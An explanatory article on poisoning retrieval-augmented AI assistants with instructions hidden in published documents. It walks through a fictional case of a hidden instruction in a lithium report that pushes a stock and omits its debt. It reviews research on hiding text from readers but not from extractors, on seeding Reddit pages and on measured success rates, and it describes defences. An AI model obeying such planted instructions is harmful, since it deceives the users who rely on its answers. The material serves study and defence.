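# Poisoning retrieval-augmented generation with instructions planted in published documents

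## How a retrieval system answers a question, and where an outsider can reach it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. On its own, it can draw only on what it learned in training, so it lacks facts such as last week's company results and sometimes makes them up. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG, give this as the reason for adding retrieval, which supplies facts the model lacks. Many search assistants, company help desks and professional research tools now work this way.

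Through the same step, anyone who can get a document into the collection the system searches has a chance of getting text into the model's input. An outsider who can only publish could therefore write a plausible research report, hide in it an instruction to any AI system that reads it, and wait for a system to retrieve it.

### From a question to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator (the firm that runs the system) assembles a collection of documents for the system to search. Software converts each document to plain text, discarding fonts, colours and page layout. It then cuts the text into passages, usually a few hundred words long, because a whole report covers too many subjects to match well against one question. Another program turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. An index stores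 each embedding with its passage.

When a question arrives, the system makes an embedding of that too. A component called the retriever scores the passages by their closeness to the question and returns the best K, where K is a small number that the operator chooses. Some systems add a reranker, a slower component that reorders those passages before the model sees them. In the notation of Tran and colleagues, with q for the question and D for a collection of N pieces of text:

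R(q, D) = Top-K of { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }, for i = 1 to N

Here E produces the embedding and σ measures how close two embeddings are. The software now pastes the K passages into a single prompt, together with the question and the operator's own standing instructions P, which might lay down a tone, a list of forbidden subjects or a rule about citing sources. The model F reads the prompt and writes the answer y:

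y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

In the formula, the operator wrote P, the person asking wrote q, and strangers may have written some or all of R(q, D), but the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a language model reads. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) locates the weakness here, because the system has no separate channels for instructions and data, and the model has no mechanism at run time for telling trusted instructions from untrusted content.

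A system that searches the live web turns the conversation into a search query and reads pages chosen by a search engine, so the operator may never have stored those pages. It then pastes passages into the prompt and produces an answer in the same way as a system that uses stored documents. Both kinds of system often attach citations, which let the reader trace a statement to its source and also make the answer look well founded.

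### The Larkmoor report

The following case and its companies are fictional. A wealth management firm gives its clients a RAG assistant that searches research notes by the firm's analysts, a licensed feed of company filings and market news, and the public web. A client some years from retirement asks whether lithium mining would be a suitable investment for part of their pension.

An attacker who holds shares in a producer called Larkmoor Lithium has anticipated questions like this and published a report on the lithium sector, with sections on battery demand, extraction costs and the main producers. Every visible sentence could be true, and a human reader would find nothing odd. The file also contains hidden text, which software extracts but a person viewing the page does not see. In it, the attacker instructs AI readers to present Larkmoor as the low-risk choice in the sector and to leave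 out its heavy debt. If the attack works, the client gets a calm, well-organised answer, with citations, that recommends Larkmoor for retirement savings.

The attacker can add material only by publishing it on the public web. They cannot edit the operator's instructions, alter the model, write to the index directly, or get into the analysts' notes or the licensed feed. Ahmed and colleagues assume a stronger outside attacker, who has no access to the model's internals and does not know the operator's instructions, but can use the chatbot like any customer, send it unlimited trial questions, and add to its documents through legitimate channels such as reviews, support tickets and indexed web pages. The Larkmoor attacker cannot send questions to the wealth manager's assistant unless they are also a client.

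The attacker also doesn't know what the client will type. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the attacker's knowledge of the question as a main way to classify the attacks it reviews. In some, the attacker knows a fixed set of questions and builds the planted text around them. In others, the attacker targets a whole family of future questions about some company, topic or claim, without knowing their wording. Larkmoor belongs to the second group, which accounts for 31 of the survey's 64 attack papers and also includes attempts to extract private records in bulk. A high published success rate against questions known in advance is little evidence that an attack would work against unknown ones.

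### Neighbouring attacks

Prompt injection is any attempt to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the chat box, so the operator can screen the message and knows whom to suspect. In the Larkmoor case, the client asks an honest question and the instructions come from a document the system retrieved. A filter on the client's message can't catch them, and they can affect every client whose question retrieves that document.

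Training-data poisoning happens earlier and lasts longer. An attacker gets text into the material a developer uses to train a model, and the harmful effect is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larkmoor's report doesn't change any parameters, so once the passage is removed from the collection, the next client who asks gets a clean answer, unless the assistant has saved the bad one.

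False-content poisoning is the attack most easily confused with a planted instruction. The attacker writes that Larkmoor has no debt and hopes that the model repeats the claim. The document contains no order to the model, so a detector that looks for orders will pass it, but anyone who checks the claim against Larkmoor's accounts will catch it. Such a detector could catch a hidden instruction, but a fact-checker would find no false claim to refute. If the model obeys the instruction, it will leave the debt out of its answer even when the licensed feed has supplied the correct figure in an adjacent passage.

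Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Ahmed and colleagues use "knowledge base poisoning" for a document with concealed instructions, whereas Tran and colleagues reserve "corpus poisoning" for misleading evidence and treat instructions in retrieved documents as prompt injection. They also note that slipping a document into the collection can serve either purpose, or can plant text that takes effect only when a question contains a chosen trigger phrase.

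### Where the idea comes from

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker steers a model through content it reads on a user's behalf. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker and the user were the same person. They compare the attack to a familiar problem in computer security, where a machine that runs any code a stranger sends it is already compromised. Because a language model takes instructions in plain language, letting it process an untrusted page comes close to running untrusted code. In the delivery route they call passive, which is also Larkmoor's, the attacker places the text in a public source, perhaps pushes the page up the search rankings, and waits for someone's query to retrieve it.

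They tested the idea on their own mock applications and on Bing Chat, the search assistant Microsoft had recently built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft's browser let Bing Chat read whatever page the user had open, so the researchers put instructions in parts of a page's code that visitors don't see, and the model followed them. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it followed the same kind of prompt when it was in a page.

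Two demonstrations by Greshake and colleagues correspond closely to the two halves of the Larkmoor instruction. In one, the planted text led the model to include an advertisement in its answer without disclosing it as advertising. In the other, they told the model to use nothing from *The New York Times*. When asked for American headlines, Bing Chat showed the newspaper among its links but left it out of the summary. When asked about the newspaper itself, it went beyond the instruction and replied that the paper had lost its credibility. It ran further searches for support, and in one session cited an article about Twitter removing the paper's verification badge, which had no bearing on the claim. Greshake and colleagues also got the assistant to summarise search results wrongly, and they name financial research, with medicine and law, as a field in which people might base decisions on such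 summaries.

This is good evidence that the attack is possible, but not of how often it works. The researchers report no success rates because they judged a long interactive conversation too hard to score and left that to others, though they say their prompts often worked at the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. To avoid harming other users, they also planted nothing where a stranger's search could find it, so every Bing Chat test began with the page already open. They believed that instructions retrieved in the wild would work as well and cited anecdotes of people addressing Bing Chat from their personal web pages, but their experiments could not confirm this.

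Later research has focused mostly on the earlier stages. Xu and colleagues place 42 of their 64 attack papers under poisoning of the collection before retrieval and only one, the Greshake paper, under instructions that act after retrieval. These counts overstate the contrast, because they classify each paper by the first point at which the attacker intervenes, and several of the 42 describe attacks that plant commands as well as claims. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers describe defences that act mainly where documents enter the collection, an imbalance that is harder to attribute to the classification method.

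### How OWASP and Google DeepMind classify it

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranked list of the ten most serious security risks in applications built on language models. Prompt injection ranks first in the August 2026 edition, as it has for three years running. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives the full list, which ranks data and model poisoning fifth and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth. The Larkmoor report arguably fits all three categories, because its instruction makes it a prompt injection, its route through the collection resembles data poisoning, and it exploits an index of embeddings to reach the client.

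OWASP's closest parallel to the Larkmoor attack is in the previous edition, where *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* describes a job applicant who hides an instruction in white text on the white background of a résumé. A RAG-based screening system takes in the hidden text with the rest, and when a recruiter later asks about the candidate, the model follows the instruction and recommends someone unqualified. The one large difference is that an employer's system has to process the résumés people send it, whereas the Larkmoor attacker needs the wealth manager's assistant to find the lithium report and select it over everything else on the subject.

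Prompt injection's first place on the list reflects expert judgement, not the number of attacks. OWASP (2026) compared its experts' ranking with thousands of real incidents, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few of them involved prompt injection. In a statement that OWASP published with the list, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity said that the ranking and the incidents agreed most clearly on a different risk, excessive agency, which means giving a system more power to act than it needs. The list doesn't show whether the low count means that prompt injection is rare or that victims seldom notice it. A client who never learns of Larkmoor's debt, for example, has no incident to report.

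Researchers at Google DeepMind start from the part of the system under attack. Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, in *AI Agent Traps*, a paper of 2026, consider AI agents, systems that browse and act with some independence, and sort the hostile content that such agents may meet into six classes. The Larkmoor report falls into at least two and can draw on two more:

- Content injection traps exploit the difference between what a person sees on a page and what software reads from it, which covers the hidden text.
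- Cognitive state traps aim at an agent's memory and knowledge bases, which covers a poisoned document in a RAG collection.
- Semantic manipulation traps distort an agent's reasoning through loaded or authoritative-sounding content. The sober tone of a sector report could have that effect without any instruction.
- Human-in-the-loop traps work on the person supervising the agent, for instance through people's readiness to trust what a machine tells them. The client's acceptance of the answer belongs here.

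The remaining classes cover content that hijacks an agent's actions and content that sets off failures across many agents at once. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* describes a scenario of the second kind, in which a fake financial report makes many trading agents sell at the same time. Larkmoor's attack needs to work on only one client at a time. The same article quotes Franklin as saying that every class has documented proof-of-concept attacks and that attackers can chain the classes together. It adds that the researchers consider the class aimed at the human supervisor still largely unexplored, so the final step of the Larkmoor attack, in which a person believes the answer, has the least evidence behind it.

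### The chain of conditions

For the attack to succeed, five things have to happen in order. The report must enter the collection (call this event I, for indexed). Text extraction must keep the hidden text (X). The retriever must return the passage that contains it (R). The model must follow the instruction (F). The client must accept the answer (A). The probability of the whole is the product of the conditional probabilities, each taken on the assumption that the earlier steps have gone the attacker's way:

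P(success) = P(I) × P(X | I) × P(R | I, X) × P(F | I, X, R) × P(A | I, X, R, F)

The numbers below are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Condition | Every link strong | Retrieval weak |
|---|---|---|
| The report enters the collection | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Extraction keeps the hidden text | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The retriever returns the passage | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| The model follows the instruction | 0.90 | 0.90 |
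| The client accepts the answer | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All five | 0.59 | 0.03 |

Even if every link succeeds 90% of the time, the attack fails about four times in ten. If the retriever returns the passage for only one question in twenty, success drops to about 3%, although the model is just as likely to obey the passage once it receives it. An experimenter who pastes the planted passage straight into the prompt sets the first three probabilities to 1. In the weak-retrieval case, that experimenter would correctly report that the model obeys 90% of the time, but that figure would overstate the danger to the wealth manager's clients by a factor of about twenty-seven. Only an end-to-end test, in which the system has to retrieve the planted document itself, accounts for the earlier links.

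The formula can be filled in with one rate from each of five studies only if each rate was measured under conditions like those the earlier steps would produce, because the steps affect one another. For example, software may extract the hidden text accurately but then split the report so that the instruction falls in one passage and the discussion of lithium as an investment in another. A retriever that returns only the investment passage has found the right report but not the instruction.

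The first two links are settled once for each document, and the other three are settled again for each question. Suppose that a thousand clients ask about lithium and the weak-retrieval numbers apply. If the report has entered the collection with its hidden text intact, the attacker can expect to mislead about 40 of them (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9), and otherwise none. A success rate of 3% per question therefore does little to deter an attacker who only has to write a report. A wealth manager who keeps the report out of the collection, or strips out its hidden text, protects all thousand clients at once.

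## Publishing a report so that it enters the collection

An operator usually fills a collection by several routes. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, saves copies of what it finds. A live web search fetches pages only when a client asks a question. The operator may also take papers from preprint servers, which are public archives where researchers post work before other experts have reviewed it, and may subscribe to a licensed feed of filings, news or broker research. Business partners such as fund managers upload documents of their own, and employees save files they expect to need again. Practice varies from firm to firm, but these are the usual arrangements:

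| Route | Who checks the document | What the check covers | After the author corrects or withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Mostly software | Duplicates, spam, file type | The old copy stays until the crawler returns or someone deletes it |
| Live web search | The search engine's ranking and spam filters | Relevance, signs of reputation or spam | The old text can appear in results until the engine revisits the page |
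| Preprint server | Moderators | Subject, format, resemblance to scholarship | Earlier versions often stay readable beside a withdrawal notice |
| Licensed feed | The provider, under contract | Who issued the document, and its format | The provider sends a correction, which the operator's software must apply |
| Partner upload | The partner's staff, then a file scanner | The right to upload, malicious code | The old file stays until someone replaces it |
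| Files that staff save | The employee who saves them | Whether the file looks useful | The copy has no link to the original and can stay for years |

Few of the people and programs in the table look for sentences addressed to an AI system. A file scanner searches for malicious code, not instructions in plain English. A moderator judges a paper as it appears on the screen. A data provider can confirm that a company issued a document without reading every line.

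An index holds copies of documents, so if an author withdraws a report, its passages and their embeddings stay in the index until the operator's software next compares them with the original. The index may also hold two copies of the same report, one from the crawler and one from a folder where an analyst saved it, and deleting one leaves the other.

### Curated indexes and live search

A curated index contains only documents its operator has chosen to admit, so an outsider will find it hard to get one in. A document that does get in competes with relatively few others and stays until someone removes it. Anyone can publish on the live web within minutes, but the new page competes with everything else written on the subject. Curation therefore mainly lowers P(I), the chance that the report enters the collection, while live search mainly lowers P(R | I, X), the chance that the system retrieves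 it. An attacker can also run searches like the assistant's on the live web to see which pages come up, but can't inspect a private index that way.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) argue that earlier research skipped one or the other of these difficulties. Studies of RAG poisoning generally assumed that the attacker could write to the collection, which is often unrealistic for a private one. Studies of how to make web content attractive to AI systems mostly assumed that the system had already found it. The three researchers instead looked for pages that AI systems already retrieve and that anyone can write on.

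### Adding text to a page that agents already read

Their subject was the deep-research agent, a system that breaks a question into many web searches and writes a long report with citations. Because the searches change from run to run, an attacker might seem to have no way of predicting which pages the agent will read. The researchers put 176 questions to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions fell into 11 groups, each made up of differently worded questions on one topic, such as cancelling a broadband contract or choosing a cryptocurrency. For each page they calculated its recurrence, the share of a group's questions for which the agent retrieved it:

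ρ(u) = (1/|Q|) × Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)], summed over every question q in Q

Here Q is the group of questions, u is a page, and R(q) is the set of pages the agent retrieved for question q. The bracketed term is 1 if u is in that set and 0 otherwise. One YouTube video comparing vacuum cleaners had a recurrence of 1 for OmniThink, which retrieved it for all 11 questions in its group.

Eight platforms for user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17–23% of everything the agents retrieved, and more than half of those pages came from Reddit. Depending on the agent, 40 to 163 of the pages from these platforms came up for at least two questions in the same group, and at least 10 of the 11 groups had such a recurring page. The number varied greatly by topic. STORM retrieved 48 recurring pages for questions about cancelling broadband, three for cryptocurrency and one for weight-loss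 supplements.

With commercial products, the researchers could see only the citations. User-written pages accounted for 623 of the 5,157 citations (12.1%) from Google's Gemini Deep Research and three of the 748 from OpenAI's Deep Research. OpenAI's product may have read more of these pages than it cited, but the gap suggests that operators can differ widely in how much they rely on them.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the effect of adding a short passage to the user-written page that each agent retrieved most often in each group. A language model wrote the passage, which recommended an invented product or service and was about 13 words long in the main test. The researchers' software sat between the agent and the search service and added the passage to the end of the chosen page's text whenever a search returned that page, so they published nothing on the real web. Otherwise, the agent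 saw ordinary results.

| Agent | Altered page came back | Report named the invented product | Report named it, counting only runs where the page came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The middle column of results equals the first multiplied by the last, because reports named the product only when the search had returned the altered page. The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as a share of generated reports, but that range comes from the last column, which covers only the runs that returned the altered page. Over all runs the figure is 22–37%, which fits the 20–40% that Triedman quoted to Indicator, a publication on digital investigations. Altering three pages per group instead of one raised it to 33–46%. In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads instead of the short extracts that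 search engines display. The researchers added a longer passage to up to three threads per group. The added text made up no more than 4% of the text retrieved, and 18–31% of reports still named the product.

One of the inventions was a cryptocurrency called BananaCoin. The researchers added 15 words about it to the search extract of a blog post and asked Co-STORM for the best cryptocurrencies for long-term growth. Its report discussed Bitcoin, Ethereum and other real currencies, then cited the altered post and presented BananaCoin as an appealing newer option for managing inflation and diversifying a portfolio. When a search on that topic returned the altered page, Co-STORM named the coin in only 30% of runs, OmniThink in 22% and STORM in none. The agents recommended an unknown roadside-assistance company far more often, and Zhang and colleagues conjecture that models treat an unknown cryptocurrency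 more cautiously. If so, the Larkmoor attacker may have an easier task than the researchers had with BananaCoin, since Larkmoor is an established producer with filings and news coverage.

Several features of the test favour the attacker. The researchers chose the pages from the agents' own search records for the same questions, and the model that wrote the passages had seen 80% of the questions. They also assumed that the added text would survive moderation and that the search engine would include it in its extract, which is only about 25 words long. A real comment far down a thread might never appear in that extract. However, they made the attack harder by always putting the passage last, where an agent is most likely to cut it off. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current models.

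The added text also contained a recommendation rather than an instruction to the model, so this was false-content poisoning. The study is strong evidence that an outsider's text can reach an agent across many differently worded questions, but it tells us little about whether the agent would obey an instruction delivered the same way.

After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements recognised that people were already attempting this kind of manipulation there, and they changed their rules. In response, the researchers ran another simulation with 460 supplement questions. The system retrieved the altered page for 99 of them, and 46 reports named a nonexistent compound. This 10% rate is well below the earlier ones, mainly because the questions were more varied and the system retrieved the page less often.

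### Why an existing page can be easier than a new site

Search engines rank pages partly by links from other sites and records of visitors, and a new website has neither. Companies spend heavily to overcome this, and Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $80 billion a year for the search optimisation industry. A comment on a popular Reddit thread needs none of that work, because the thread already ranks well. Search engines also tend to revisit busy pages often, so a new comment can appear in results sooner. When the agent cites the page, the reader sees a familiar address.

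The attacker can find such pages with ordinary searches. Triedman told Indicator that each run of one of these agents costs about two cents, so a large trial over many questions would cost a couple of hundred dollars.

Moderators can delete an attacker's comment, other users can vote it down, and later comments can bury it. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how long such text survives, but they cite two cases in which dubious material lasted for years. One editor wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history for the Chinese Wikipedia, and they went unnoticed for over a decade. Google's AI summaries once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke.

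### What Google and Forcepoint found on the public web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. Google's researchers first picked out pages containing phrases typical of prompt injection. Most of these pages were harmless, because articles that explain the attack quote the same phrases. The researchers then used the Gemini model to sort the pages by apparent intent, and people reviewed the results.

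Many of the instructions that remained were pranks, such as telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some site owners asked AI assistants to include helpful context when summarizing their pages. Others tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Still others wanted AI assistants to promote their business over its competitors, which is close to Larkmoor's aim. Google classified attempts to steal data or delete a user's files as malicious, and found that most were simple experiments by individuals.

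Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google reads this as a sign of growing interest and expects attacks to increase in scale and sophistication. But it gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The archive also leaves out most social media, so the scan covers little of the material that Zhang and colleagues found agents relied on.

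The security firm Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* in the same week. It describes ten live websites with instructions for AI systems. These include instructions for a payment-enabled agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, and others to reveal secret access keys or delete files. Several are hard to take seriously, such as a request for a poem about corn and another, which also promotes the site's author as a consultant, to insert the word "cows" repeatedly. Sewani writes that a real-world action follows in every case, but his evidence is code from the pages, with no record of an agent that obeyed.

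He also found similar wording on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two reports and concludes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Shared wording is weak evidence of coordination, since people can copy a well-known phrase from articles that quote it.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report the counts that Google left out. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, they searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The true number must be higher, because they searched for known English phrases and would have missed unfamiliar wording. In a larger set of 15,387 instructions, which also drew on two other search tools, about one in fifteen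 promoted content or a product. Far more aimed to disrupt AI systems or stop them from reusing a site's material.

Khodayari and colleagues also checked archived copies of the affected pages to see how long the instructions last. Of the copies available, 93% from three months earlier already contained an instruction, as did 77% from six months earlier and 66% from a year earlier. These figures overstate how long planted text lasts, because they exclude pages from which it had already been removed. When the researchers reopened the pages in January 2026, about 34% of the instructions placed within the pages' HTML elements were gone, though some of those sites may have shown automated visitors a different version.

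In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents pay in cryptocurrency. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, one site posed as the home of a programming library and used tricks to raise its search ranking. Zscaler traced the operator to ten code repositories, each connected with malicious sites. Some of these sites asked agents to pay small sums for market analyses. In a sealed-off test, 4 of 26 models made the payment. The operator's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but never the amount the site requested, so there is no sign that a real agent paid. Even so, one operator was running several related sites and working to raise their rank, which is more organised than the isolated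 experiments that Google described in April.

### Which of the assistant's sources would admit the Larkmoor report

These studies cover only the public web, one of the assistant's three sources, so I base what follows about the licensed feed and the analysts' notes on how firms usually run them.

The report is least likely to enter the collection through the licensed feed, which takes filings from companies and news from publishers under contract. The attacker is only a shareholder with a website. A journalist might repeat some of the report's figures in an article that the feed would carry, but the article would not contain the hidden text.

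The analysts' notes are closed to outsiders too, but an analyst could add the report by mistake. Quoting a paragraph would do no harm, because it would copy only the visible words, but saving the whole file to a folder that the assistant searches would also copy the hidden instruction. The assistant might then present the report to clients as the firm's own research, and the file would stay in the folder even if the attacker's website disappeared.

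A report published on the public web would enter the collection almost automatically, because nobody has to approve a new page, but the attacker has to choose where to put it. On their own site, they control the whole file and can hide text in it, but the site has no reputation with search engines. A comment in a popular investment forum would benefit from the forum's reputation, but it would have to be short. Forums also generally strip out the formatting that hides text, so moderators and other investors would see any instruction. Khodayari and colleagues found that site operators had placed 81% of the instructions they counted, and that fewer than 2% were in comments and other posts by users. These counts fit the pattern, though many site operators were only trying to keep AI systems off their pages.

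The wealth manager has the most difficulty with hosts that accept whole files from the public, such as preprint servers and document-sharing sites. Their addresses look reputable, and many deliver the author's file unchanged.

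## Hiding an instruction from readers but not from software

When a host delivers the Larkmoor file unchanged, it delivers the report both as the page that a viewer program draws on the screen and as the text that software extracts for the index. The attacker needs the instruction to appear in the extracted text but nowhere on the drawn page.

### Why a page has two versions

A PDF stores a page as a list of drawing commands that place numbered shapes from a font at a given position, size and colour. A viewer carries out these commands to display the page. A text extractor instead looks up each number in a separate table to find the letter it stands for, then strings the letters together. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, point out that the PDF standard doesn't require the extracted text to match what the viewer displays. They don't regard this as a fault in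 the format, because the separate text lets people search a document, copy from it or listen to it through a screen reader, and the format is much older than language models.

In web pages, too, the HTML contains the words, and style rules determine where or whether a browser displays them. A program that reads the HTML but ignores the style rules also extracts words hidden from visitors. Word-processor files have a setting that hides selected text. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a compliance report with a false security certification hidden this way. Two extractors, markitdown and python-docx, returned the false claim as ordinary report text.

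Optical character recognition (OCR) software makes a picture of the page and recognises the letters by their shapes, so it gets roughly what a person would see. But it is slow. Drawing the pages and running OCR on a set of academic papers took Liu and Ming more than 20 seconds per file on average, which gives an operator with a million documents a strong reason to extract the text directly.

Liu and Ming express what a safe system needs as two conditions. Let V(D) be the claims a person can see in document D, and let Xₑ(D) be the claims in the text that extractor e returns:

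- Soundness: Xₑ(D) contains no material claim that is missing from V(D) or contradicts it.
- Completeness: Xₑ(D) leaves out nothing in V(D) whose absence would change the result of the task.

Larkmoor's hidden instruction violates soundness, if an instruction counts as a claim. Completeness can fail even without an attacker. According to *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, extractors for Word files drop footnotes, headers, text boxes and tracked insertions. If one of the wealth manager's analysts had mentioned Larkmoor's debt only in a footnote, the assistant might never receive that information.

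### Kinds of hidden text

| Hiding place | Why a person misses it | Direct text extraction | OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | The letters match the background | Usually keeps it, since colour makes no difference to the letters | Misses it if no contrast remains |
| Size | The letters look like a speck or a thin line | Usually keeps it, though some services drop text of almost no size | Misses the smallest letters and may read larger ones |
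| Transparency | The viewer paints nothing | Usually keeps it | Misses it |
| Position | The text lies beyond the page edge or under an image | Varies from tool to tool | Misses it |
| Metadata | Few readers open a file's properties | Keeps it only if the software adds the properties to the text | Misses it |
| Markup | Browsers don't display comments, or labels meant for screen readers | Varies with the extractor's rules | Misses it |
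| Invisible characters | The characters have no width, or look like ordinary letters | Keeps them unless a cleaning step removes them | Misses characters without width and reads look-alikes as the letters they resemble |

White text on a white page is the oldest of these methods. Website owners used it about 25 years ago to feed extra keywords to search engines, according to the trade publication Search Engine Journal. The text survives extraction because a program can extract words without knowing their colour.

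Much hidden text is legitimate, which makes it hard to ban. *Ultraviolet*, a guide to PDF contents from the software company OneOffTech, explains that scanning software lays transparent text over the picture of each page so that people can search it. An extractor that dropped all transparent text would return nothing from many scanned documents. Web pages also contain image descriptions and other labels for blind visitors, and comments that programmers leave in the code for one another. These comments don't appear on the displayed page but can remain in the raw text a model receives. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) mentions this route in its review of earlier attacks.

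Tools also differ in which hidden text they extract. Liu and Ming tested ten programs that can both display a PDF and extract its text. All ten extracted text set in a near-zero font size, but only three extracted text placed beyond the edge of the page.

Other techniques use only visible text, so a filter that searches for invisible text doesn't detect them. Because an extractor looks up letters in a table, a file can display one word and give the extractor another. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, by Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, studied the equivalent for web fonts, where the shape on the screen doesn't match the underlying character. In other files, a person reads across two columns, while the extractor reads down one and then the other, and so pairs labels with the wrong figures.

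All of this text is hidden only from someone viewing the page normally. Anyone who copies the whole page into a plain text editor will generally see white or transparent text, and a screen reader may speak it aloud.

### How much survives extraction

A loader opens a file and passes its text to the rest of a RAG system. In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) built a toolkit of 19 techniques for tampering with what loaders return from Word, HTML and PDF files. Some techniques inject content that a reader doesn't see, and others obscure content that the loader should have returned. The attack succeeded in 74.4% of 357 test scenarios across five popular loaders. The researchers also report high success rates against six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants service.

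The 74.4% describes a set of techniques that the researchers chose, so it isn't the chance that a particular hidden sentence will reach a particular index. For a given file and loader, that outcome hardly varies. Liu and Ming tested 25 techniques on seven commercial AI services and repeated each test ten times. When the task was to summarise a document, 69 pairings of a technique with a service worked at least once, and 65 of those worked at least eight times out of ten. When the task was to answer a question about a document, 100 pairings worked at least once, and 96 of those worked at least eight times. In the chain of conditions, P(X | I) is therefore close to 0 or 1 for any one operator, but an attacker can't tell which without knowing what software the wealth manager uses.

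Every service in that study let through some of the 25 techniques, from 12 for Google's Gemini 3 to 21 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A technique counted if it worked at least once in ten tries. This is a generous rule, but the repeat figures suggest that a stricter one would change little. The test documents contained hidden claims or altered answers, and Liu and Ming counted a success when the model reported the planted version as part of the document. No model produced a planted claim in any of the 1,260 trials they ran with untampered copies of the same documents, which rules out lucky guesses.

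The results depended more on the software that prepared the file than on the model:

- Three Anthropic models of different sizes let through the same 15 techniques.
- GPT-5.4 let through 21 when the researchers used OpenAI's own programming interface and 17 when they reached it through Microsoft's cloud service.
- Gemini 3 let through 12 by way of its programming interface and none in its web chat, which apparently read short files as page images. When the researchers submitted a much longer file to the web chat, the number rose to 21, with no sign to the user that anything had changed.

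An operator therefore can't tell from a model's name whether hidden text will reach it. Two common open-source extractors in the study, PyPDF and PDFMiner, returned every kind of hidden text that Liu and Ming tried. If the wealth manager built the assistant with either one, Larkmoor's instruction would very probably enter the index intact.

The study covers the extraction of hidden text well, but it doesn't test whether a system would retrieve the file or whether a model would follow instructions hidden in it. The researchers uploaded each file themselves and planted no commands. A model that repeats a hidden claim about a certificate might still not follow a hidden command.

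### Hidden text on web pages, before and after cleaning

In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) built a benchmark called OpenRAG-Soc from 6,200 pages in the style of social media. They planted instructions in five places: page elements styled as hidden, text positioned off the screen, image descriptions, labels for screen readers, and text containing zero-width characters. A RAG system then retrieved five passages for each question. The prompt already told the model not to follow instructions in the retrieved text.

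The researchers then added three defences. The first removed hidden elements and risky labels from the HTML. The second deleted zero-width characters and replaced look-alike characters. The third made the model cite a source for every sentence and regenerated any sentence without a citation. The table gives the share of questions for which the model followed the planted instruction.

| Where the instruction was | No added defence | HTML cleaning | Character cleaning | All three defences |
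|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Screen-reader labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

HTML cleaning cut the rate for hidden page elements by nearly two thirds, and character cleaning cut the rate for zero-width characters, but each barely changed the other's rate. Neither made much difference to screen-reader labels, so the fall from about 9% to 5% in that row must come mainly from the citation rule.

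After a program had removed hidden elements, 12.3% of the instructions in hidden elements still worked. This is probably because about half of the 6,200 pages were variants with the planted text in plain view, which no search for hidden text would remove. Of the attacks that survived every defence, Guo and Wei found that 49% were visible commands in the body of the page and 31% relied on look-alike or zero-width characters inside code samples. In the remaining 20%, the user's question happened to ask for much the same thing as the planted instruction.

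The results were similar on 2,350 real pages from blogs, product documentation and technical forums, where the three defences together lowered the rate from 22.7% to 4.3%. Against instructions that the researchers had adapted to get past defences, they lowered it from 28.9% to 5.4%. HTML cleaning added only about 3% to the time per question, and using both kinds of cleaning reduced the share of questions the system could answer by just two percentage points or so.

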